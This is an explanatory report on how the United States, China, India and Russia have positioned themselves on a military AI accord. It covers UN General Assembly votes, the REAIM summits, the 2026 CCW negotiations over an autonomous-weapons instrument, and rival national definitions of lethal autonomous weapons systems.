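# Great-power objections to a military AI accord: the United States, China, India and Russia

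## What would a military AI accord cover, and who has agreed to what so far?

A military AI accord is an international agreement, binding or voluntary, that limits or guides how armed forces use artificial intelligence. No binding accord exists yet. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and military AI more broadly since 2023. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to military AI. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions before striking. Governments disagree about whether AI needs more rules. The United States, China, India and Russia all have nuclear weapons and are parties to the treaty under which the main talks take place. Each has resisted some part of what other governments have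 proposed.

### What armed forces use AI for

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that a soldier launches towards a stretch of road qualifies if it then picks out and strikes a vehicle by itself, but not if a pilot chooses the target from a screen, however advanced the drone's navigation. The UN mandate uses the name "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), and governments still argue over several words of the definition, including "lethal". Activists quoted in Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) say that forces have already used drones capable of striking independently in a few conflicts, though not widely.

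Decision-support systems propose targets or actions, and a person then decides. An accord on autonomous weapons could fail to cover most of this software because a human decision, though perhaps a hurried one, comes between the recommendation and the attack. In a 2025 report, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, summarised governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, write that those governments hoped for speed, precision and fewer errors than humans make. Their fears included less time for targeting decisions and unintended escalation. Only 31 states submitted views for the report, against 73 for a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before. Bruun and colleagues take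 the difference as a sign that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons, which helps to explain why the most detailed draft rules concern those weapons.

AI can also be used in nuclear command, control and communications. These are the sensors, links and procedures that leaders rely on to learn of an attack and order a response. This use raises concerns about strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first in a crisis. A false alarm, or a warning that leaves a president only a few minutes to respond, could undermine that stability even if no machine ever fires a weapon.

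Much of the argument is about how directly a person must control each attack. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, while a human "on the loop" supervises the weapon and can stop it. The draft under discussion in Geneva uses a broader phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which does not necessarily require approval of each attack. According to Bruun and colleagues, most states there accept that the control needed for lawful use depends on the circumstances. A government can therefore endorse human control in general but reject a requirement that a person approve each attack.

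### Three kinds of accord

The most ambitious proposal is a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The CCW's rules on particular weapons are set out in annexed protocols, each of which legally binds the states that consent to it. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all CCW parties, has led the work on autonomous weapons. Its mandate for 2024–26 was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what sort of instrument, so the elements could end up in a binding protocol or a voluntary text.

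Support has grown in the group for a two-tier structure. States would prohibit any autonomous weapon that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, and they would place limits and requirements on all others. The chair's working draft also covers how to characterise the weapons, measures to help forces comply with the law, and accountability. A protocol on these lines would be narrower than an accord on all military AI. It would not regulate logistics software or intelligence analysis, and it would cover a targeting aid only if the aid were part of a weapon that met the definition.

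A political declaration is a public pledge by governments that creates no legal duty, so it is easier to sign and can cover more topics. The main examples come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands began in The Hague in 2023 and which continued in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Their outcome texts are titled "Call to Action", "Blueprint for Action" and "Pathways to Action", respectively. According to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026), the A Coruña text had 20 points, including human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, and training for personnel who use the systems. The United States leads a separate declaration, the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

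The third kind of accord is a promise that humans, not machines, will decide on any use of nuclear weapons. Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree to this in his 2025 report. The promise would not cover conventional weapons, so a state could make it while rejecting any limit on autonomous drones.

### How each forum decides

The CCW decides by consensus, without a vote, so any party can block a decision by objecting. This rule applies when the expert group settles a text, when a conference of the parties decides whether to open negotiations, and when the parties adopt a protocol. Each of the four powers therefore has a veto at every stage, as does every other party. A government seldom needs to use its veto openly. It can ask for weaker wording or another year of discussion, and the others must accept this or end without a result. A state that lets a protocol pass can still decline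 to ratify it.

Each of the 193 member states in the UN General Assembly has one vote, and resolutions pass by majority, so no single state can block one. Draft resolutions on weapons go first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security and includes every member state. The committee votes in October or November, and the full Assembly usually votes on the same texts in December. Under the UN Charter these resolutions are only recommendations, so they create no treaty obligation, even for governments that voted in favour. The votes are still useful evidence of where governments stand.

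The Security Council can impose legal duties. The United States, China and Russia can veto its resolutions, but India, which has no permanent seat, cannot. The Council has only discussed military AI so far. South Korea convened a debate on AI and international security in September 2025 to exchange views.

At a REAIM summit, each country chooses whether to endorse the outcome document. A country that refuses cannot stop others from endorsing it, but its refusal lowers the document's weight. States could also write a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A great power could not veto such a treaty but could decline to join it.

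### What the four powers have done

In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn count about sixty endorsements for each of the first two REAIM texts but don't list the endorsers. In 2026 only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China did not endorse it.

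The General Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and its requests have changed. In the first resolution it requested a report from the secretary-general on governments' views. In 2024 it arranged two days of informal consultations in New York, which 96 states attended the following May. The 2025 resolution went further and called on the CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, states voted for a resolution that urges the negotiation of rules, according to *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, a report in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior. A government that voted differently in 2023 and 2025 was therefore voting on somewhat different requests.

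The 2023 count is from the First Committee, as reported in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The 2024 and 2025 counts are from the full Assembly, as reported in the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, respectively. *India's Explanation of Vote* (2024), from the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, records India's abstention in November 2024. The October 2026 count comes from Excélsior's report rather than a UN record. Its date falls in the weeks when the First Committee votes, before the full Assembly's December session.

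In the table, a dash means that the source gives no position for that state, and "changed" marks a departure from the year before.

| Text | United States | China | India | Russia | Overall result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM "Call to Action", 2023 | – | – | – | – | About 60 endorsed | Horowitz and Kahn |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Leads it | – | – | – | – | Bruun and colleagues |
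| REAIM "Blueprint for Action", 2024 | – | – | – | – | About 60 endorsed | Horowitz and Kahn |
| REAIM "Pathways to Action", 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | – | – | 35 of 85 endorsed | Capacity |
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, November 2023 | For | Abstained | Against | Against | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | United Nations |
| Autonomous weapons, General Assembly, December 2024 | For | Not against | Abstained in First Committee (changed) | Against | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining | United Nations; Bruun and colleagues; Permanent Mission of India to the UN |
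| Autonomous weapons, General Assembly, December 2025 | Against (changed) | Abstained | For or not voting (changed) | Against | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | United Nations |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 | Against | Abstained | Not against | Against | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | Excélsior |

The United States changed its position the most, from support in 2023 and 2024 to opposition in 2025 and 2026. India moved the other way, voting against the 2023 text as one of five opponents and abstaining in committee a year later. In December 2025 it was listed as neither an opponent nor an abstainer, but that does not prove it voted in favour, because 16 of the 193 members did not vote. The evidence on India is even weaker for October 2026, because Excélsior names all five opponents but only some of the nine abstainers. Russia voted against every year. China abstained in 2023, 2025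 and 2026. It was not among the three opponents in December 2024, but it could have voted in favour, abstained or not voted.

Small changes in the vote totals mean little. Support in the First Committee fell from 161 states in 2024 to 156 in November 2025, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), both published by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns internationally for a treaty. But eight fewer states took part in the 2025 vote, and 164 states supported the same resolution when the full Assembly voted on it less than four weeks later.

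States that vote the same way on a whole resolution can still disagree about its parts. India and Russia both opposed the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. When the First Committee voted separately on eleven of its paragraphs, India alone voted against the opening one, which affirmed that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to these weapons. The vote on that paragraph was 148 to 1, with 12 abstentions.

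A state's position on autonomous weapons does not settle its position on military AI in general. On 1 December 2025, the day of the third autonomous-weapons vote, the Assembly also adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The resolution arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026. The United States and Russia voted against it. China and India neither opposed it nor abstained, although China had abstained on autonomous weapons. The Assembly also voted that day on AI in nuclear command, and the states divided differently on that resolution.

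The CCW parties agreed in Geneva in September 2026 on the expert group's text, which defines lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW review conference ended on 21 November with a pledge of further talks on new rules within two years. However, the parties left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

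## What happened to the proposed rules in Geneva in 2026?

In September 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a set of elements for an instrument on autonomous weapons. In November, the CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, had to decide whether to start turning those elements into a treaty. Both decisions required consensus, and both times a few governments obtained weaker wording shortly before the deadline.

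### The September report

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, wrote a working draft in 2024 from governments' proposals and revised it over the next two years. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The following week, governments commented on the report at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. Their statements appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript and not an official record.

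In den Bosch told the meeting that the elements describe which weapons count as lethal autonomous weapons systems and affirm that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons. They require control and human judgment so that forces comply with the law, and they list measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. They also cover accountability, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted with approval that an armed force cannot transfer this to a machine.

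Governments disagreed about how much the report prohibits. France saw a two-tier text with "clear prohibitions". Brazil said the final version weakened the prohibitions in earlier drafts, and Cuba complained that some had disappeared. These accounts are easier to reconcile if the surviving prohibitions mostly restate existing law. The ICRC described the report in similar terms, as recalling general rules without giving specific guidance to people who develop and use the weapons. Banning weapons that forces cannot use lawfully resolves little unless governments also agree on which weapons those are.

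The group deleted the tests that could have answered that question. Ireland compared the result with the chair's draft of 5 June and found that it no longer included the need for predictability, reliability and traceability. A weapon is predictable if a commander can foresee what it will do, reliable if it performs as intended each time, and traceable if an investigator can reconstruct afterwards why it struck a particular target. Ireland also regretted the loss of a reference to ethical perspectives and of a requirement for a new legal review when someone modifies a weapon. Norway noted the omission of a rule that a person must authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or target parameters. Without that rule, the system could change its targets after a commander had approved them, without further authorisation.

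The ICRC wanted two bans, one on unpredictable autonomous weapons and one on those that target people. Neither is in the final text, although the ICRC said a ban on unpredictable weapons had found broad support in the group. The text does keep part of the idea of predictability. In den Bosch said the risk measures rest on a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects "can be understood" in different circumstances. That is looser than a ban, because a government could claim to understand a weapon's likely effects without showing that the weapon behaves consistently.

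According to the Cypriot newspaper Politis, Human Rights Watch, which followed the talks, reported that the text also no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons, and that its scope had narrowed from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law. The narrower scope may not apply to every paragraph, since In den Bosch and Brazil both described the passage on human judgment as concerning "international law applicable in armed conflict", which can cover more than humanitarian law.

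Politis also relays a Washington Post investigation that attributes much of the weakening to the United States and Russia, which pressed for changes to several provisions that had wide support. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the talks who told the Post that it was "death by a thousand paper cuts". Magnus Løvold is not neutral, because he works for Lex International, which campaigns for new international law. But Austria's statement at the preparatory meeting partly supports the Post's account. It said that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes "at last minute".

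The American delegation gave a more benign explanation, saying that the group had lacked time to agree on some subjects, including when and how states should review modified weapons. It said it wanted to continue work on them. Norway, which supports a treaty, also said that some measures had not matured in time. Lack of time and last-minute objections may both have contributed, since a late objection is hard to resolve before the session ends. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists no formal meeting for the last Friday morning, so the public recordings probably miss some of the final bargaining.

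Supporters of a treaty accepted the report anyway. Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations but gave states a solid basis for negotiation, and the ICRC argued that negotiators could restore the missing provisions later. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements without prejudging what kind of instrument might contain them, and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

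### Rival plans for the next stage

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted quick negotiations. In October they proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, ending with the expert group submitting a draft protocol. Løvold reports that their proposal took the September elements as its starting point and listed no prohibitions of its own. Three campaign organisations wanted the same timetable, and in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) they urged the conference to adopt a one-year mandate for a protocol.

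On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, proposed a slower version. Negotiators would have met for 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). This gave them five more days than the seven states had proposed and an extra year to consult their capitals. They would still have produced a draft protocol, which could become binding law.

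The United States wanted a much longer process and insisted on five years, according to a Euronews report relayed in Інше ТВ's *Росія гальмує спробу ООН врегулювати питання «роботів-убивць» зі штучним інтелектом* (2026). In its September statement, it had already asked for "almost certainly a multi-year mandate", with more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law. Løvold adds that both the United States and Russia had made clear that they preferred voluntary guidelines to a protocol. The five-year plan therefore differed from Schialer's in its likely outcome as well as its length.

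Russia wanted less than that, saying in September that the expert group "should remain a forum for discussions" and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It was still willing to renew the group's mandate and called the CCW the best place for the subject, so it could support further talks while refusing to negotiate.

Some governments took positions between these camps. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore circulated a paper on the options open to the conference. Singapore also hoped for binding rules but warned against adopting them too early, because a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build these weapons. On a related point, the Philippines said that autonomous weapons concern every country and that the great military powers should not dominate the discussion.

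The number of states in favour depends on what exactly they were supporting. Before the September session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text, including 66 of the 128 CCW parties, a majority. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* cited Reuters' figure of about 100 states that wanted binding rules fairly soon. On 29 October, 163 states voted for the General Assembly committee's resolution, which called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". An instrument need not be binding, so the vote does not show that all 163 wanted a treaty.

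### Five days in November

The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November and stopped almost at once. Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, which prevented the parties from adopting an agenda. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador presiding, ordered informal consultations but had found no solution six hours later. The parties then did much of the week's work in private. Accounts of the drafting come mainly from delegates who spoke to reporters and campaigners.

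*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed of these accounts. Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the plan were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. One proposal was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs in the group's expiring mandate. That change would have given the experts another round of the work they had just finished.

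Another alternative replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments", which could have been voluntary. Delegates also debated what the text would do. One heavily qualified sentence suggested that the text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". With that wording, a government that considers existing law sufficient could oppose any new restriction as unnecessary.

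On Friday afternoon a compromise called a "framework protocol" appeared. Under it, negotiators would have specified and codified the humanitarian law that applies, set out measures to implement it, and developed further rules "where appropriate". This kept the form of a binding agreement but gave up most of the promise of new rules. The term also caused confusion because the CCW is itself a framework convention, and Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know how another framework would fit beneath it.

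The deadline passed that evening. The delegates moved to a smaller room upstairs because technicians needed the assembly hall for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship, as AFP reported in HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. Before midnight, delegates huddled around Russia's representative for a long time, and later fifteen of them negotiated on a staircase.

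Supporters of a treaty made their largest concessions that night. They first dropped the word "framework" and returned to a plain "protocol". The next draft described "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol". This made a binding protocol the default, so opponents would have had to argue against it. A further draft dropped the presumption and referred only to "binding and non-binding elements", which still meant that some part of the result would be binding.

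By about two in the morning, the draft no longer contained that promise. It now proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer specified whether any of the prohibitions would be legally binding. The words "by consensus" also made the CCW's usual practice part of the mandate, which would make it harder for a frustrated majority to call for a vote later.

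Russia still refused. According to Løvold, it reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. Experts can elaborate a text without any government admitting that it has begun treaty negotiations. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" removed more of the substance, because the final wording no longer requires the two-tier structure the group had spent three years developing. The talks ended after four o'clock, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

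Accounts differ on how far Russia was responsible for this. A diplomat told AFP before the end that "only one delegation" actively opposed a process focused on negotiations. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* cites a Guardian report that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and said the American delegates had looked for a way to reach consensus. According to Løvold, delegates heard in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept negotiations of any kind.

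Løvold nevertheless blames the United States as well. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, told reporters that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that Russia forced the last two changes and the United States had worked for a longer process and a non-binding result without openly blocking the conference. While Russia refused the word "negotiate", the United States did not have to decide whether to use its own veto.

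### What China, India and the large European states wanted

China committed itself to little in public. In September it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and hoped that the conference would reach a mutually acceptable mandate. It abstained in the October vote. According to Antena 3, the Guardian listed China during the conference among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Being open to a protocol is compatible with abstaining, and other governments cannot tell from either position which rules China would accept. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted in The Straits Times, called the Chinese position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

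At the September meeting, India had said it wanted the conference to endorse the elements, which it called a strong and carefully balanced foundation, and to give the group "sufficient time" to continue its deliberations. It did not ask for negotiations. It also warned against stigmatising new technologies and against parallel sets of rules in other forums. Neither Løvold nor the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, mentions any Indian intervention in November. The mandate is close to what India had requested, with more time and no commitment to a treaty, but this does not show that India helped bring it about.

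Reports conflict on the positions of Britain, France and Germany. The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН* cites the Guardian for the claim that all three, along with South Korea, Japan and Turkey, wanted only a politically binding text. Antena 3, also citing the Guardian, repeats the claim but adds that European and NATO states said they supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one.

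France wanted some binding rules, but not necessarily a treaty in which every provision binds. This contradicts the claim that it opposed all binding law. In September it said the next mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument", though it would work with others on any mandate that could command consensus. In November it proposed a mixture of legally binding and non-binding measures, according to Інше ТВ.

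The British and German statements are vaguer. Germany looked forward to work on "a meaningful instrument" without specifying its legal force. Britain asked for a mandate that would build on the September report and preserve the consensus behind it, but did not mention negotiations or binding rules. In their September statements, neither government rejected or asked for a protocol, though they may have gone further in closed sessions, as the Guardian's account implies. None of the three joined the seven states that had proposed a protocol within a year.

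### What the experts must settle from 2027

Under its new mandate, the expert group is to draft an instrument and advise the parties on what legal force to give it, with a binding protocol as one option, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Løvold writes only that the instrument's legal status is unsettled. A single government can stop the group from recommending a protocol, or block the protocol later when the CCW parties meet to adopt it.

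The experts must also decide what the instrument would contain, now that the mandate no longer mentions prohibitions and restrictions. Progress may be easiest on the review of modified weapons, which the United States and France named in September as unfinished work and whose removal Ireland had regretted. Bans on unpredictable weapons and those that target people will be harder, because they would rule out whole categories of weapon rather than just add a step before use.

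The group works by consensus, and it finished its September report on time because it left out provisions that some governments would not accept. A 2028 deadline could lead to similar omissions from the instrument.

### Progress or failure?

Thöni called the November result a significant achievement because the CCW had agreed to start work on an international instrument after more than ten years of discussion. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it a significant achievement but was more guarded. She said that Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and that the possibility was "still open; it's not closed". She also regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention, Anews reports.

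The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told the Associated Press that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". According to InfoCom, a diplomat from a country that supports new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

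The new mandate is a modest advance on the previous one, because the experts must now produce an instrument rather than only formulate elements of one. It is still a clear defeat for most CCW parties, which gave up the protocol, the negotiations and the explicit reference to prohibitions that they had supported at the start of the week. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Nakamitsu urged governments to begin work within the new mandate as early as the following Monday.

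## Why can the four powers not agree on a definition?

The United States, China, India and Russia accepted a common description of lethal autonomous weapons systems when the expert group adopted its report in September 2026. But governments used this working characterisation to organise their discussions and did not accept it as the legal definition for a treaty. They still disagree about which weapons a treaty should cover. Bruun and colleagues trace the technical arguments over wording to governments' interests in making the rules broad or narrow. A state that owns or plans to build a weapon has a reason to prefer a definition that excludes it.

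### The American definition

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target means to use force against it. The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop, such as a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles by itself but that a sailor can switch off.

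A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. The weapon may find and track possible targets, suggest them to the operator, choose when to fire and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force, and a weapon can meet its definition without using AI. It does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons.

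Most of this wording dates from 2012, and according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the 2012 definition became widely used in the international debate. That definition referred to a "human operator", while the 2023 version refers only to an "operator". Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the change does not let a machine take the operator's place.

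### China's two categories

China proposed a much narrower definition in a 2018 paper for the expert group, which listed five characteristics. The weapon is lethal. It is fully autonomous, with no human intervention or control at any point in its task. Nobody can terminate it once it has started. It is indiscriminate, killing regardless of the circumstances or the target. It also evolves by itself, learning from its surroundings until its abilities exceed what people expected. A weapon must apparently have all five to meet the definition. Few commanders would want such a weapon, since it could just as easily kill their own soldiers.

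China later divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable systems. It would prohibit the unacceptable ones, which have the five characteristics. Acceptable systems stay under human control, can be suspended at any time, and can be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. Some weapons fit neither description. For example, a missile may distinguish well between targets, and so not be indiscriminate, but be impossible to suspend after launch.

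By 2026 China was proposing a less extreme definition, which did not require a weapon to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or capable of learning. Automatic transcripts of the expert group's final session, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), show that on 31 August China proposed limiting the text to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". The Chinese delegate gave the example of a device that marks or lights up targets on a battlefield but might kill someone in extreme circumstances.

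The chair, In den Bosch, replied that designers' intentions are a poor guide to how armies use weapons. He cited the German 88-millimetre gun, which was built to shoot at aircraft but proved highly effective against tanks.

### Russia and India

Russia's working definition covers fully autonomous unmanned devices, other than ordnance, that carry out combat or support missions without any involvement by an operator. Ordnance includes bombs and missiles, so the exception could exclude a drone that destroys itself on impact but not an uncrewed vehicle that fires missiles. The requirement that no operator be involved narrows the definition further. If choosing the target or being able to stop the attack counts as involvement, few weapons now in use would qualify.

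Russia was more flexible during the final session. It accepted a description based on what a system can do and said it would not insist on its own phrase, "causing death to a person". But it wanted the text to mention lethal consequences and argued that the group should stay within its mandate, which concerns lethal systems. It also treated the paragraph as a foundation for the group's future work, which helps explain why it cared about non-binding wording.

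India has expressed its position mainly through the changes it requested to the chair's text, rather than in a separate definition like the American one. According to Bruun and colleagues, India, Japan and Singapore wanted the text to cover only systems that perform all three functions under discussion: identifying possible targets, selecting one and engaging it. They feared that a definition without identification would also cover weapons such as guided missiles.

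India also proposed replacing "can" with "designed to". "Can" covers any weapon with the relevant ability, whereas "designed to" covers only weapons whose makers intended them to work that way. India later said it could accept a compromise between the two. In its requests, India has been clearer about which weapons it wants to exclude than about which it would include.

### What the Geneva text covers

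Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that the chair's draft in 2025 described systems that could "select and engage" a target. The chair restored "identify" before the 2026 sessions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, and the word appears in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December. The change favoured India, Japan and Singapore. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and Britain had argued that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that an extra condition might narrow the text.

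Under the opening sentence of the adopted characterisation, a system counts as an autonomous weapon system if its weapons and other components can together perform all three functions, including using force against the target, without its operators intervening. The components need not be in one machine, so a radar, a computer and a missile launcher in three different places could form a single system.

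The draft that governments debated on 31 August also excluded systems if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined the "specific target or specific group of targets". A system would still meet the definition if people had only programmed a set of potential targets into it. The exclusion is close to the American distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", which would make clear that a human had chosen every target in the group. In den Bosch kept his wording because the alternative would have made "group" superfluous.

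The exclusion is harder to apply when a system operates for a long time. Ireland, supporting a Brazilian proposal, said that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer and farther a system operates. A weapon that waits for several hours might strike after civilians have moved close to the target. In den Bosch therefore suggested that people must also determine "the moment of engagement" before a system could be excluded from the characterisation. Pakistan called this the most important improvement in the draft.

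Governments that feared the text would cover their existing weapons objected. Turkey said it would now include loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike, and "fire and forget" missiles, which need no guidance from the operator after launch. Singapore cited missiles and torpedoes, and India cited cruise missiles and weapons that go off when something triggers them. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead, while the United States preferred "the timing of the attack". A United Nations transcript shows that on 3 September, with a day and a half left, In den Bosch asked delegates not to discuss the paragraph because he was still working on it.

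Pressure to leave out existing weapons also came from outside the four powers. Czechia wanted to make sure the text did not automatically cover air and missile defences, which often have to react too quickly for a person to give approval.

### The dispute over "lethal"

Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition, arguing that it appears in the group's mandate and title. Most governments wanted to delete it. They argued that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon, and that the word could create a loophole for systems that injure people or destroy property. As a compromise, the ICRC suggested keeping "lethal" but adding that a system still counts when its use does not kill anyone. Israel and the United States initially supported this.

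The argument returned in August 2026, when the United States and South Korea asked for the words "with lethal force" in the opening sentence. Panama objected that a civilian might lose a limb in an attack and survive. It also asked what the phrase meant, since international humanitarian law does not define it. Russia asked the same question, though it wanted some reference to lethality. In den Bosch admitted that he had included the phrase because he needed it to reach consensus.

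Supporters replied that the phrase described what a system could do, so a lethal weapon would remain covered even if a particular attack only wounded someone or damaged a building. Pakistan, which had not asked for the phrase, said it could consider the wording only on that understanding. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a weapon was a lethal autonomous weapons system until it had fired.

Switzerland proposed deleting "lethal" from the opening sentence and keeping "with force". The United States said it could be open-minded, and the group adopted "with force". The official name still contains "lethal", but the opening sentence does not require a weapon to kill. This was a modest concession for the United States, whose own directive already covers non-lethal force, and a larger one for China, which had wanted to limit the text to weapons built mainly to kill people.

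### Why decision-support software falls outside

All these definitions concern weapons that choose targets without a person. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, a legal analysis published at the US military academy at West Point in August 2026, calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon system. Decision-support software lacks this capacity because a person selects the target.

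The American directive leads to a similar result. It applies only to weapon systems, which would exclude a separate program that analyses images and lists possible targets. But a semi-autonomous weapon may include software that suggests targets to its operator, so the directive could cover the same program if engineers build it into a weapon, though not when it runs in a headquarters.

In Geneva, Australia raised the related problem of decision-support systems that supply information to an autonomous weapon. It said that the text was not meant to cover them and that Australia was open to wording that made this clearer. Software that sends its chosen targets straight to a launcher, with no person intervening, could form a single autonomous weapon system with the launcher, but it does not if an officer has to approve each target.

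None of the definitions measures how carefully the officer decides, which weakens this boundary. An officer who spends two seconds on each name in a long list has still formally selected the targets. A government could argue that approval this quick is not a real decision, but it would then need a rule about the quality of human judgment rather than a new category of weapon.

### Three systems under each definition

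Three hypothetical cases illustrate the differences. In the first, an air force launches a loitering munition to destroy enemy radars. The operator chooses the area and the type of radar and can recall the munition, but the munition selects the particular radar. In the second, a drone pilot chooses a vehicle on a screen, and the drone then steers itself over the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link. In the third, a headquarters uses software that lists possible targets for an officer to approve.

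The table shows how each definition applies to these systems. The results are inferences from the wording, not government decisions. The results for the Geneva text are based on the adopted opening sentence and the exclusion clause as it stood at the start of the final session. International humanitarian law applies to attacks with all three systems, so the last column lists only additional rules.

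| Definition | Radar-hunting munition | Self-steering drone | Target-listing software | Additional rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 directive | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Outside, unless part of a weapon | The directive covers both weapons, and the munition also needs senior approval |
| China, five criteria | Outside, because it is selective and the operator can recall it | Outside | Outside | No ban on any of the three |
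| China, August 2026 proposal | Outside, because its main purpose is to destroy equipment | Outside | Outside | None |
| Russia | Probably outside, as ordnance | Outside, because the pilot is involved | Outside | None |
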